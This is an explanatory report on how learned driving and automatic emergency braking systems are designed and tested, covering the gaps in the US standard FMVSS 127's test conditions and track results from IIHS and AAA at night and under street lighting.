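# Do learned driving and braking policies stay safe outside the conditions they were tested in?

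## Learned driving and braking policies and how they are tested

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* defines AEB as sensors and sub-systems that together detect an imminent crash, brake if the driver has not, and add force if the driver is braking too gently. Other systems also steer, and some do most of the driving while a human supervises.

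*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) traces a shift in automated driving from rules written by engineers to neural networks trained on examples. A learned perception-to-control policy ("policy" for short) is a trained system that maps sensor input to a driving command such as steering or braking. Engineers can read a written rule and work out what it will do at any speed, but they can't do this from a network's weights. The case for a policy's safety therefore rests mostly on tests, each run at one speed, on one road and under one lighting condition.

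### Three ways from sensor to command

In the first design, a trained network finds and labels objects, and hand-written rules decide from their positions and speeds whether to brake. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) published the code and full safety argument for one such system in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*. SMIRK is a pedestrian AEB that runs in a simulator. When its radar detects an object, software computes the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. For example, a car doing 60 km/h with a stopped car 40 m ahead has 2.4 s. If the time is below 4 s, the latest camera image goes to a network trained to find pedestrians. If that network reports one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written checks reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes all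 these checks.

The resemblance check is meant to prevent "ghost braking", or braking for no reason, which Borg and colleagues rate as very hard for a driver to counteract. But if fog makes an image look unfamiliar, the image could fail the same check and the car would not brake for a real pedestrian.

The written braking rules vary between systems. AEB algorithms around 2021 mostly used fixed logic that triggered braking when the time to collision fell below a threshold, usually 2 s, according to *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021); one refinement raised the threshold on slippery roads. The simplified AEB in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) brakes moderately below 1.6 s and fully below 0.6 s, and only once a predicted collision has persisted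 for more than 0.3 s. The monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) also uses the time left before braking must begin and a number based on the deceleration needed to avoid the crash. Such rules always give the same output for the same input, and an engineer can compute that output in advance. The uncertainty is in whether, and how soon, the detector reports the pedestrian to them.

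In the second design, a network takes part in the braking decision itself. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has deployed in its fleet. The network receives 60 frames, about three seconds, of position, velocity, acceleration and heading for the car and each object tracked by the perception software, but no pixels. It outputs the probability that braking is needed, and AEB triggers when that probability passes a set threshold. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed time-to-collision rules become brittle when sensors are noisy or tracking is inaccurate. They compare their system with a "rule-only" AEB, which suggests that their system also uses written rules alongside the network.

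*Dual-AEB* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a different version of this design. A time-to-collision rule makes a quick first decision, and a language model that also takes in front-camera video then confirms or changes it. The language model is meant to help in cases a rule handles badly, such as a pedestrian still hidden in a blind spot, or a truck carrying an advertisement with a face on it, which a detector may report as a person. In simulated driving, adding Dual-AEB to one driving system raised its score from 39.4 to 45.2, but the share of scenarios it completed stayed at 10%. The language model was queried every 2.5 s in those runs. A car at 60 km/h covers nearly 42 m in that time, so in a sudden emergency the system has to rely on the rule alone.

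In the third design, called end-to-end, one network takes in the camera image and outputs the command, without producing an object list. The policies that Ghalan and colleagues built are small examples. They take a front camera image, cropped and shrunk to as little as 84 by 28 pixels, and output a steering value five times a second, while a separate controller holds the speed constant. Training can tune the whole network for good driving, whereas separately trained stages pass their errors on to later stages. Failures are harder to diagnose, though. An investigator of a SMIRK-type system can check whether the detector reported the pedestrian, but a single network provides very little to examine besides the steering value. Zhang and colleagues list opaque decisions and inconsistent performance on unseen scenarios among the weaknesses of end-to-end braking.

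Some driving systems combine a learned policy with hand-written rules. *GatedVLA*, an end-to-end driving system from 2026, lost more points to at-fault collisions than to anything else in a simulated driving challenge. In most of those collisions it ran into a slower car ahead, so its developers added a hand-written emergency-braking rule.

### What is known about production cars

As far as public statements show, AEB on sale today usually uses the first design. Mobileye, a large supplier of camera systems, uses neural networks to detect and classify vehicles and pedestrians, according to its AEB product director, Shimon Solodkin, in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025). *Ideal Car* (Zhu, 2023) reports that the usual sensors were a camera and a radar until December 2022, when Li Auto began using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, in its braking decisions.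 Adding lidar matters particularly for lighting conditions, because lidar supplies its own light.

The other two designs have begun to appear in production cars. Wang and colleagues believe that theirs is the first learning-based AEB in mass production. Nio, another Chinese carmaker, made a similar claim in July 2024, when a change log quoted on Moomoo announced the industry's first end-to-end AEB, which learns from human driving. ("End-to-end" may be used more loosely in a change log than in a research paper.) Both claims imply that braking decisions in production cars were hand-written until very recently. Tesla has gone furthest towards the third design. Tesla's *Article 39* describes a network that imitates good human driving as the core of FSD, the company's driver-supervised system. Since September 2026, FSD has also been able to take over from an inattentive driver who is steering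 by hand, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026).

Makers rarely publish their software or say what data they trained it on. Mobileye discloses more than most. Its *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) reports that the company tuned its AEB with some 200,000 hours of driving over 11 million km, in daylight, dawn, dusk, twilight and night, but does not give the hours for each condition. When Driving Vision News asked Solodkin for the best, average and worst time the system needs to detect an object, the answer gave only distances. SEMA News reported that the trade body for aftermarket parts wanted NHTSA to make carmakers share, among other things, the limits within which their AEB is supposed to operate. For most cars, then, outsiders can learn what the policy does only by testing the car.

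### What half a second costs

Small failures of perception matter because AEB acts so late. Take a car at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, with a stationary target ahead and brakes that slow it by 9 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road). The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{16.7^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 15.4 \text{ m}$$

So the car must start braking at least 15.4 m from the target to avoid hitting it. If the detector reports the target half a second after the car passes that point, the car has travelled another 8.3 m at full speed and has only 7.1 m left to brake. It then hits the target at 12.2 m/s, or about 44 km/h.

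In general, a delay of $t$ seconds leads to an impact at $v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2avt}$. Because of the square root, impact speed rises fastest over the first fractions of a second. A delay of 0.1 s, which is one frame at SMIRK's minimum rate of ten images a second, already leads to an impact at 20 km/h. With a delay of 0.93 s, the car does not brake at all before impact. These figures are slightly optimistic because real brakes also need time to build up pressure.

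Earlier detection gives a system more time before it must brake. Solodkin considers detection at 40 m sufficient for the night-time scenarios in the US rule. At 60 km/h, that leaves 24.6 m, or about 1.5 s, before the last safe moment to brake. If weak light cut the detection distance to 20 m, this margin would shrink to under 0.3 s. A system could compensate by braking earlier, on weaker evidence. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) links shorter system delays and earlier triggers to more avoided pedestrian collisions, but warns that triggers set too early make a system hypersensitive and prone to false alarms.

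### Training data and the road

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to train an end-to-end policy, teaches a network to copy an expert's commands from recorded examples. Given a camera frame from a left-hand bend, for instance, the network learns to output the steering angle the expert used there. The method's well-known weakness is that a good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from anywhere else, and a policy that drifts a little soon receives images for which it has no example to copy. Ghalan and colleagues, whose expert was a steering formula with access to the true route, addressed this with DAgger (dataset aggregation). They let the partly trained policy drive, used the formula to calculate the right correction wherever the car wandered, added those frames to the training data and trained the policy again.

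Light and weather can also leave gaps in training coverage, which is how fully the training data spans the conditions in which the policy will be used. For example, a pedestrian detector trained only on noon and midnight images has poor coverage of dusk. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use, as when a policy trained through a dry summer is first used on a wet night.

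How much coverage a policy needs depends on its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, light and weather in which it is meant to work. A motorway assistant meant only for dry days needs no training images of snowy village streets. Borg and colleagues fully specified SMIRK's domain and deliberately kept it small: rural single-lane asphalt, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. Even for this domain, they required training images of people at all distances from 10 to 100 m, at every pace from standing to a 15 km/h run, from every angle and partly hidden. A production car's AEB has to work in a much larger domain.

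### Open and closed loop

An open-loop test scores a policy's output on recorded input without executing it. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes tuning a braking rule this way, by replaying logged drives. An early setting triggered at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. It also triggered in 29 of 46 drives in which nothing was wrong. Replay takes little effort and quickly reveals such trade-offs, but it can't show whether a second of braking would have prevented the crash, because the recorded car's motion doesn't change when the policy brakes.

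In a closed-loop test, the policy's commands move the vehicle, which changes the policy's next input. If a car steers slightly left, its next camera frame is taken from slightly further left, so errors can build up. In the set-up of Ghalan and colleagues, a simulated car at 32 km/h has 0.67 m to spare on either side of its lane. By their formula, a steering error of less than one degree uses up that margin if it lasts 1.85 s. An open-loop score could easily miss an error that small.

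Many tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop. Wang and colleagues replay recorded traffic until their AEB triggers and then simulate the car's braking, but the other road users keep following the recording and don't react to the braking. Before enabling the brakes, they ran the network in "shadow mode" on real roads, logging what it would have done. Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, although the traffic is real.

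### What passing the tests leaves open

All of this evidence, open-loop or closed-loop, comes from a limited number of test conditions. A test condition is one combination of everything a test fixes, namely speed, light, weather, road and target. Let $C$ be the set of all conditions in the operational design domain and $T$ the finite set of conditions that have been tested. The policy behaves safely in every condition in $T$, and the question is what this implies about the rest of $C$.

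Test results support conclusions about untested conditions only with a further premise about how behaviour changes as conditions change. For some quantities, physics supplies a good premise. If a car detects a pedestrian at 40 m and stops in time from 60 km/h, it will also stop in time from 50 km/h with the same detection distance and braking, because stopping distance is shorter at lower speeds. There is no comparable law for how detection distance changes as the light fades from noon to street lamps, because that depends on what a network has learned from its training data.

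Two kinds of untested condition need separate treatment. One kind is intermediate, lying between tested conditions. For example, NHTSA's pedestrian tests include daylight and darkness, and a lit street at dusk falls between them. An intermediate condition can be worse than the tested conditions on either side. In simulation, Ghalan and colleagues found a policy whose steering strayed further on a partial blend of a clear and a foggy image than on the fully foggy one. Untested combinations of tested conditions are also intermediate. A car may have passed at 60 km/h by day and at 40 km/h by night but never been tested at 60 km/h by night.

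Other conditions lie outside the tested range, such as fog when no test included fog. These have tested conditions on only one side, so even a policy whose behaviour changes smoothly from one condition to the next may act very differently in them than it did in the tests. The policy may still have been trained in fog, since makers don't necessarily train on the same conditions that regulators test, and the public usually sees only which conditions were tested. A maker can also exclude fog from the operational design domain, but owners will still drive in fog with AEB switched on.

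## What regulations and safety ratings test, and what they leave out

The US rule on AEB is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 lb). The full text, published in the government's online legal code (eCFR) as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, specifies test conditions down to the temperature of the brakes. In some conditions a car must avoid the crash, in others it only has to brake, and in many the standard appears to require nothing.

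### Operating and avoiding

FMVSS 127 has two main requirements. The first is that AEB must operate when a collision is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h towards a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h towards a pedestrian. The second is stricter but applies only in a set of track tests, where the car must warn the driver and then brake without touching the target.

The speeds in the track tests are lower. AEB must avoid hitting a stationary car from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without the tester braking. In a second version of the test, at 70 to 100 km/h, the tester presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to decelerate the car at 0.4 g, which is fairly gentle braking. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 m in that second and then needs about 98 m to stop. AEB therefore has to add braking force to avoid contact unless the warning comes at least 4.5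 s before impact.

The standard has no collision-avoidance test above 100 km/h. At 130 km/h the system must still brake, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow the car. Braking at 9 m/s², a car needs 43 m to stop from 100 km/h and 90 m from 145 km/h. A system that first detects a stopped car at 60 m can therefore avoid it from 100 km/h but will hit it from 145 km/h, and the standard permits both results.

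### Ranges and fixed points

Most of the test parameters in FMVSS 127 are ranges, and the tester may choose any value within them, so a maker cannot tune a car for a short list of speeds. The ranges cover the car's speed, the air temperature (0 to 40 °C), the gap to a car ahead that is about to brake (12 to 40 m) and how hard that car brakes (0.3 to 0.5 g). The tester may also choose any cruise-control setting and drive the car anywhere for as long as they like before the run begins.

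US carmakers certify their own vehicles under FMVSS 127, the federal standard for automatic emergency braking. NHTSA may later buy a car and test it at any speed in the standard's range, such as 37 km/h or 58 km/h, so the maker needs to be confident about every speed. The standard does not permit any failed runs. The maker and NHTSA can test only some of the infinitely many conditions it covers, and FMVSS 127 lets the maker decide how many runs justify confidence in the rest.

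The tests use only set values for a few parameters. In tests where the car ahead brakes, both cars start at either 50 or 80 km/h. Pedestrian mannequins move at 5 or 8 km/h or stand still. Both false-alarm tests take place at 80 km/h.

### The gap between daylight and darkness

The tests are run in one of two ranges of light. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux (the unit of light falling on a surface) on the test surface, and dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux, not counting the car's own headlamps. Neither test covers the light levels between these limits, which span a factor of 10,000.

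Much everyday driving happens in the gap between the light levels that FMVSS 127 tests. Bright moonlight gives around 0.2 lux, and street lamps typically give a road between 5 and 30 lux. At dusk, light falls through nearly the whole gap in about an hour. No FMVSS 127 test therefore includes the lighting conditions of a person crossing a lit city street in the evening.

The natural reading of the standard seems to be that the duty to operate does not apply between 0.2 lux, where the dark test range ends, and 2,000 lux, where the daylight range starts. AEB must operate "under the conditions specified in S6", the part of the standard that lists the test conditions. S6 lists only those two ranges for light, and the standard gives no other conditions for the duty. A lawyer could still argue that these limits bind the tester and not the car, since S6 mostly describes how to run a test.

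The same wording weakens a safeguard for drivers. The car must show a warning light if AEB adjusts its performance in a way that no longer meets the requirements. But those requirements apply only in the S6 conditions, so a system that became less sensitive at dusk would apparently not have to turn on the light. NHTSA could still use its separate power to order a recall for a safety defect, but it would usually do so after crashes or complaints.

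The gap would matter little if automatic emergency braking performed worst in darkness, but none of the standard's tests can check whether it does.

Even in the dark range, testers run only some of the tests. AEB must operate towards a car ahead at night, but testers run all the tests with a vehicle ahead in daylight, so they never check that it avoids one in the dark. They also do not drive within 25 degrees of the sun's direction, or of the opposite direction, while the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. At Denver's latitude in late March and late September, the sun is that low for roughly the first and last 80 minutes of daylight, so someone who commutes east in the morning and west in the evening could make both journeys in untested light.

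### Weather, roads and surroundings

Testers do not run tests in rain or snow, or when fog, smoke or ash reduces visibility. The road must be dry, smooth and nearly level, with high friction. The car must have clean sensors, and it approaches its target in a straight line.

Rain can shorten the distance at which the system detects a pedestrian, and it lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car at 60 km/h needs 27.8 m to stop, compared with 15.4 m at 9 m/s². Braking must begin 12 m earlier, even though the camera may detect the pedestrian later. FMVSS 127 tests neither effect, though the German motoring club ADAC has run trials in bad weather.

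The surroundings are also unusually empty. The car never passes under a bridge, gantry or overhead sign, and nothing may stand within 7.4 m of its path on either side, apart from the test's own props. An ordinary street has parked cars, railings, trees and bus shelters well within that distance. A learned detector could mistake one of these for a person, or they could make a real person harder to detect. Radar can have similar trouble with metal objects.

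### The pedestrian tests

FMVSS 127 has six pedestrian scenarios. In three, an adult mannequin crosses the road in full view. In two of these it walks from the right at 5 km/h and would meet either the middle of the car's front or a point a quarter of the way in from the right. In the other it comes from the left at 8 km/h, about the pace of a slow run. In the fourth scenario, a child mannequin comes out from behind two parked cars. In the last two, an adult stands still in the car's path or walks along it, facing away from the car. The top test speed is 60 km/h for the crossing adults, 50 km/h for the child, 55 km/h for the standing adult and 65 km/h for the one walking ahead.

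The child's test has the lowest top speed because the child is hidden for so long. When the parked cars stand at the minimum distance of 2.2 m to the right of the test car's centre line, the child comes into view about 1.6 s before reaching the middle of the car's path. A car travelling at 50 km/h is then about 22 m away and needs 10.7 m to stop when braking at 9 m/s². This leaves the system around 0.8 s to detect the child, decide to brake and build brake pressure.

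Only three of the six scenarios also take place in darkness: the adult crossing from the right towards the middle of the car, the standing adult and the adult walking ahead. Testers run each once with low beams and once with high beams. The standard therefore has no dark test with a child, with anyone coming from the left or with anyone stepping out from behind an obstacle. A car could pass the child's test by day and the adult's test by night and still fail to stop for a child at night, which is an untested combination of the kind described earlier.

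The tests include no cyclists. The only targets are a dummy car and the adult and child mannequins. When NHTSA proposed the rule in 2023, Ken McLeod of the League of American Bicyclists welcomed it as likely to save lives but objected that it left out cyclists, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023).

### The false-alarm tests

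A system could pass every avoidance test by braking too readily, so FMVSS 127 also tests for needless braking. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. Both tests take place in daylight, and the car passes if AEB adds less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver.

Real false alarms have more varied causes. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, reports that truck drivers told US regulators about needless braking set off by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a bend. NHTSA has also been investigating some Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. In some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane. FMVSS 127 does not cover these heavy trucks, and their systems may differ from those in cars. Still,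 the drivers' two examples involve a bend and an overhead structure, and the standard's tests include neither.

The table compares the two duties in FMVSS 127 and lists what lies outside both.

| | AEB must operate | AEB must avoid contact in tests | Outside both duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed towards a vehicle ahead | 10–145 km/h | 10–80 km/h; up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Above 145 km/h |
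| Speed towards a pedestrian | 10–73 km/h | From 10 km/h up to 50–65 km/h, depending on the scenario | Above 73 km/h |
| Light, vehicle ahead | At least 2,000 lux or at most 0.2 lux | At least 2,000 lux | Dusk, most street lighting, low sun ahead or behind |
| Light, pedestrian | At least 2,000 lux or at most 0.2 lux | The same, but only three of six scenarios in the dark | Dusk, most street lighting, low sun ahead or behind |
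| Weather | Dry and clear, 0–40 °C | The same | Rain, snow, fog, smoke, frost |
| Road | Dry, smooth, slope of at most 1% | The same, with a straight approach | Wet, icy, rough or steep roads |
| Surroundings | Nothing overhead or within 7.4 m of the path | The same, plus two parked cars in the child's test | Bridges, gantries, most roadside objects |

### European rules and consumer ratings

A European law made AEB standard on cars in 2022, as Streetsblog USA notes. The technical requirements are in UN Regulation 152, which many countries outside Europe also apply. When the regulation took effect in 2020, it required AEB to work between 10 and 60 km/h when approaching cars and between 20 and 60 km/h when approaching pedestrians. Its performance limits applied on dry, level roads in at least 1,000 lux for cars and 2,000 lux for pedestrians, so they did not cover night driving. Near the top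 of the speed range, the regulation also allowed the car to hit the target at a reduced speed.

The 2020 text was broader than FMVSS 127 in one respect. It allowed for AEB performing worse in other conditions, but the system could not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it worked there. A manufacturer could not, for example, disable AEB at dusk. Amendments have since added cyclists and revised some limits. Researchers have also generated new scenarios from those in the regulation.

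A car must pass regulations to go on sale, but it can still be sold with a low star rating, so safety rating programmes can set harder tests. Euro NCAP, the main European programme, has tested pedestrian AEB at night since 2018, with some of the tests under street lamps. Those tests cover at least one light level that FMVSS 127 leaves out.

Before Euro NCAP overhauled its protocols for 2026, carmakers sent it predicted results for a grid of test speeds, and it checked a sample of them on the track. This method covers more conditions without the expense of testing each one on the track. If the sample is random, a carmaker that exaggerates its results risks being caught, but the unchecked results still depend on the carmaker's own data.

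The American equivalent, NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), has been slower. In December 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian AEB to the programme and update its existing AEB tests, starting with model year 2026 cars. In September 2025 it postponed the changes by one model year (NHTSA, 2025).

### Why regulators keep to a few repeatable conditions

There are good reasons for some of these omissions. US law requires safety standards to be practicable and to state their requirements in objective terms. If a failed test can take a car off the market, its maker needs to know in advance what counts as a failure, and a second laboratory must be able to reproduce the result. FMVSS 127 therefore requires the car to stay within 1.6 km/h of the chosen speed and 0.3 m of the intended line during a run, and the mannequin's speed to stay within 0.4 km/h of its own target. Natural rain varies from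 minute to minute, so if one car passed in the rain and another failed, a change in the rain might explain the difference.

The number of test runs also rises quickly with each added condition. If a laboratory runs the pedestrian tests at 10 km/h intervals, plus the top speed of each range, it needs 74 runs to cover the light settings the standard now prescribes. Adding four light levels between darkness and daylight, each on a dry and a wet road, would take another 288 runs, even with no repeats. Adding fog, cyclists or different clothing would multiply the number again.

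These arguments explain well why the tests leave out natural rain and fog. They are much weaker for street lighting, because a laboratory can install lamps, measure the light level and reproduce it a year later, as Euro NCAP's night tests show. Adding one or two intermediate light levels to the pedestrian scenarios would take some tens of extra runs and wouldn't make the tests harder to repeat. The same is true of testing with a child mannequin in the dark, which needs only equipment the standard already uses.

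### The proposed delay

FMVSS 127 has been in dispute since NHTSA issued it in May 2024. Carmakers and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned for changes within weeks. That November, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in the test with the hidden child, and denied most of the other requests. The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since the following month while the Trump administration reviews the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

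On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking (AEB) mandate from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, which is open for public comment for 60 days after its official publication. The title of the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, wrongly suggests that the change is final. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may deviate and add procedures to check that AEB detects its own malfunctions.

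NHTSA's main reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary NCAP tests of model year 2025 cars, AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates or light levels, so it is hard to tell how far the cars fell short. But the finding suggests that production systems are still unreliable in the prescribed conditions, not just in unusual ones. According to the notice, as quoted by Land Line, another reason is that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles by 2029 and so could not legally sell them.

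Safety groups oppose the delay. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls it unnecessary because the industry already had more than five years and 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The National Consumers League (2026) also objected. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it includes any cars whose AEB would fail the rule's requirements. However, the delay would postpone a rule that NHTSA has estimated would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, Boursorama's French version of a Reuters story.

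The carmakers welcomed the proposal but want the requirements themselves changed. According to Boursorama, the Alliance considers it unrealistic to require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 100 km/h. Above 80 km/h, under the standard, the driver is assumed to be braking too. The Alliance's head, John Bozzella, predicts that under the current rule cars would brake erratically and confuse their drivers, and that carmakers might withdraw some models.

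Bozzella's worry about erratic braking has some basis, since a system must brake earlier to avoid contact from a higher speed, which risks more false alarms. FMVSS 127 has many tests for late braking and only two for needless braking, so a maker could pass them all with a system that brakes too readily on real roads. This supports adding false-alarm tests at least as much as it supports lowering the test speeds. NHTSA is asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, but none of its announced changes would add a test between 0.2 and 2,000 lux.

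## Production cars outside the prescribed conditions

Motoring clubs and insurers have tested production cars in several conditions that FMVSS 127 leaves out. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has run trials under street lighting. AAA, a federation of American motoring clubs, and ADAC in Germany have put the pedestrian mannequin in reflective clothing, and ADAC has driven cars through artificial rain and fog. Testers can change one condition at a time, but most of these trials involve fewer than ten cars. Crash records cover many more cars in real traffic, where light, speed and type of road change together.

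### Darkness

The largest set of track results comes from IIHS's rating tests. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed 5,894 runs by 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. Some runs took place by day and others at night, with either high or low beams. One of their measures was the brake threat number (BTN), which is the deceleration a car needs to stop before the mannequin, divided by the greatest deceleration it can achieve:

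$$\text{BTN} = \frac{v^2 / 2d}{a_{\max}}$$

Here $v$ is the closing speed and $d$ is the distance left. When the BTN is above 1, the car can no longer stop in time. For example, a car that starts braking 12 m from a mannequin at 60 km/h needs to decelerate at 11.6 m/s². If its brakes can provide only 9 m/s², its BTN is 1.3.

By day, the average system braked in time to avoid the mannequin at closing speeds up to 67 km/h. At night, it did so up to the same speed with high beams, but only up to 49 km/h with low beams. FMVSS 127 will require cars using low beams to avoid a crossing adult from speeds up to 60 km/h, so the average car in this sample would not comply.

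Even these figures probably overstate the cars' performance. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues left out runs in which AEB never triggered, so a complete failure to respond to the mannequin did not lower the average. They dropped 15% of the original 6,919 runs, some for other reasons. IIHS ran these tests at no more than 60 km/h, so the 67 km/h figure is an extrapolation.

Since high beams restored daytime performance, the main problem at night seems to be a lack of light. However, a smaller trial found no clear link between good headlights and better performance. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (IIHS, 2022) describes how eight small SUVs did in the IIHS pedestrian tests in full darkness. The two worst performers on low beams had headlights that IIHS rates as good, while the best performer, a Toyota C-HR, had poor headlights.

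Radar didn't guarantee good braking in the dark either. The two SUVs with only cameras did about as well in the dark as three of those with a camera and radar. The Volkswagen Taos, which had only radar, performed the same at night as in daylight, but its daylight performance was the worst of the eight. A buyer therefore can't tell from a list of a car's sensors how well it will brake for pedestrians at night.

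Newer cars do better. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports tests in which four recent cars were driven at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road, on low beams and without street lighting. The driver released the accelerator within half a second of any warning but did not brake. The cars avoided the mannequin in 12 of 20 runs. When AAA ran this test on older versions of the same models in 2019, no car braked or gave a warning in any of 16 runs.

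IIHS started rating pedestrian AEB at night between the two trials, which gave makers a reason to improve it. Its daytime ratings may have had a similar effect earlier. In 2019, when IIHS began requiring good pedestrian AEB for its safety awards, one in five of the vehicles it tested earned the top rating. Among 2021 models, nearly half of the tested systems did, according to IIHS. Makers seem to improve their systems quickly in the conditions that testers choose, but this alone shows little about how the systems perform in other conditions.

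AAA also repeated its test by day, and with the mannequin dressed in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that American road workers wear. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the mannequin.

| | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
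| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The results varied between runs of the same test. At night, with the mannequin in ordinary clothing, the Accord stopped in time twice, hit the mannequin at 17.5 km/h once and hit it at full speed twice. AAA held the car's speed to within 1.6 km/h and its position to within 0.3 m, so small differences must have decided whether the system responded. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence of safety even in the condition tested. Five successful runs are not much stronger evidence, because a car that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all five.

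The Tesla's results show that daylight isn't always easier. Its AEB braked in all ten night runs but in none of the five daytime runs with ordinary clothing, two of which ended in impacts at about 26 km/h. According to AAA, the AEB didn't brake in daylight because regenerative braking, in which the electric motor slows the car once the driver lifts off the accelerator, was enough to avoid impact. That can't explain the two runs in which the car hit the mannequin.

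In the other three, regenerative braking can't have stopped the car in time either. The car slowed at no more than 0.2 g, so stopping from 40 km/h would have taken about 31 m, but the warnings came 25 to 27 m from the mannequin. Slowing down presumably gave the mannequin just enough time to leave the car's path, with 14 to 22 cm to spare. A driver who ignored the warning and kept a foot on the accelerator might have hit it.

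### Street lighting

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 SUVs without street lighting and at 10 and 20 lux, two light levels between FMVSS 127's dark and daylight ranges. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux at pedestrian crossings. An adult mannequin in one of four outfits crossed from the near or far side of the road while the car approached at 40 km/h on low beams. Each combination of light, outfit and side had up to three runs. Some additional runs used high beams, bringing the total to 167 runs.

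Overall, the cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs. The table shows the average percentage by which the Honda and the Mazda, using low beams, slowed before reaching the mannequin. A figure of 100% would mean that the car always stopped in time.

| Outfit | Honda, no street light | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, no street light | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
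|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More light usually helped, or at least did no harm. With the mannequin in black or in the jacket, the Mazda slowed more as the light increased. With white clothing, it slowed slightly less, but the difference was too small to mean much. One sentence in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) compares two outfits at 20 lux, though readers could take it to mean that the Mazda did worse at 20 lux than at 10.

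The Honda was the only car that did worse with more light. When the mannequin wore white, the Honda cut its speed by 95% at 10 lux but only by 62% at 20 lux. That drop is hard to reconcile with Kidd and Spivey's conclusion that there was no evidence of added light making performance worse. It could be chance, since each figure averages at most six runs, and two runs in six with no slowing would lower the average that much. More runs would settle this cheaply.

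The Subaru's only collision also happened at an intermediate light level. The car hit the mannequin with reflective strips once at 10 lux, but always avoided it in darkness and at 20 lux. One collision doesn't establish a weakness at 10 lux, but testing only in darkness and at 20 lux would have missed the collision.

The table is stronger evidence about combinations of conditions. With black clothing and no street light, the Mazda's speed reduction was 30%. Changing only the street lighting, to 20 lux, raised it by 54 percentage points, and changing only the clothing, to the reflective jacket, raised it by 23. An engineer who knew only these results and added both gains to the 30% would predict that the car stops every time. With both changes together, the speed reduction was 62%.

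Changing one condition at a time would also have misled the engineer about the Honda, but in the opposite direction. White clothing made no difference in darkness, and 10 lux of light added only 9 points with black clothing, but the two together raised the figure to 95%.

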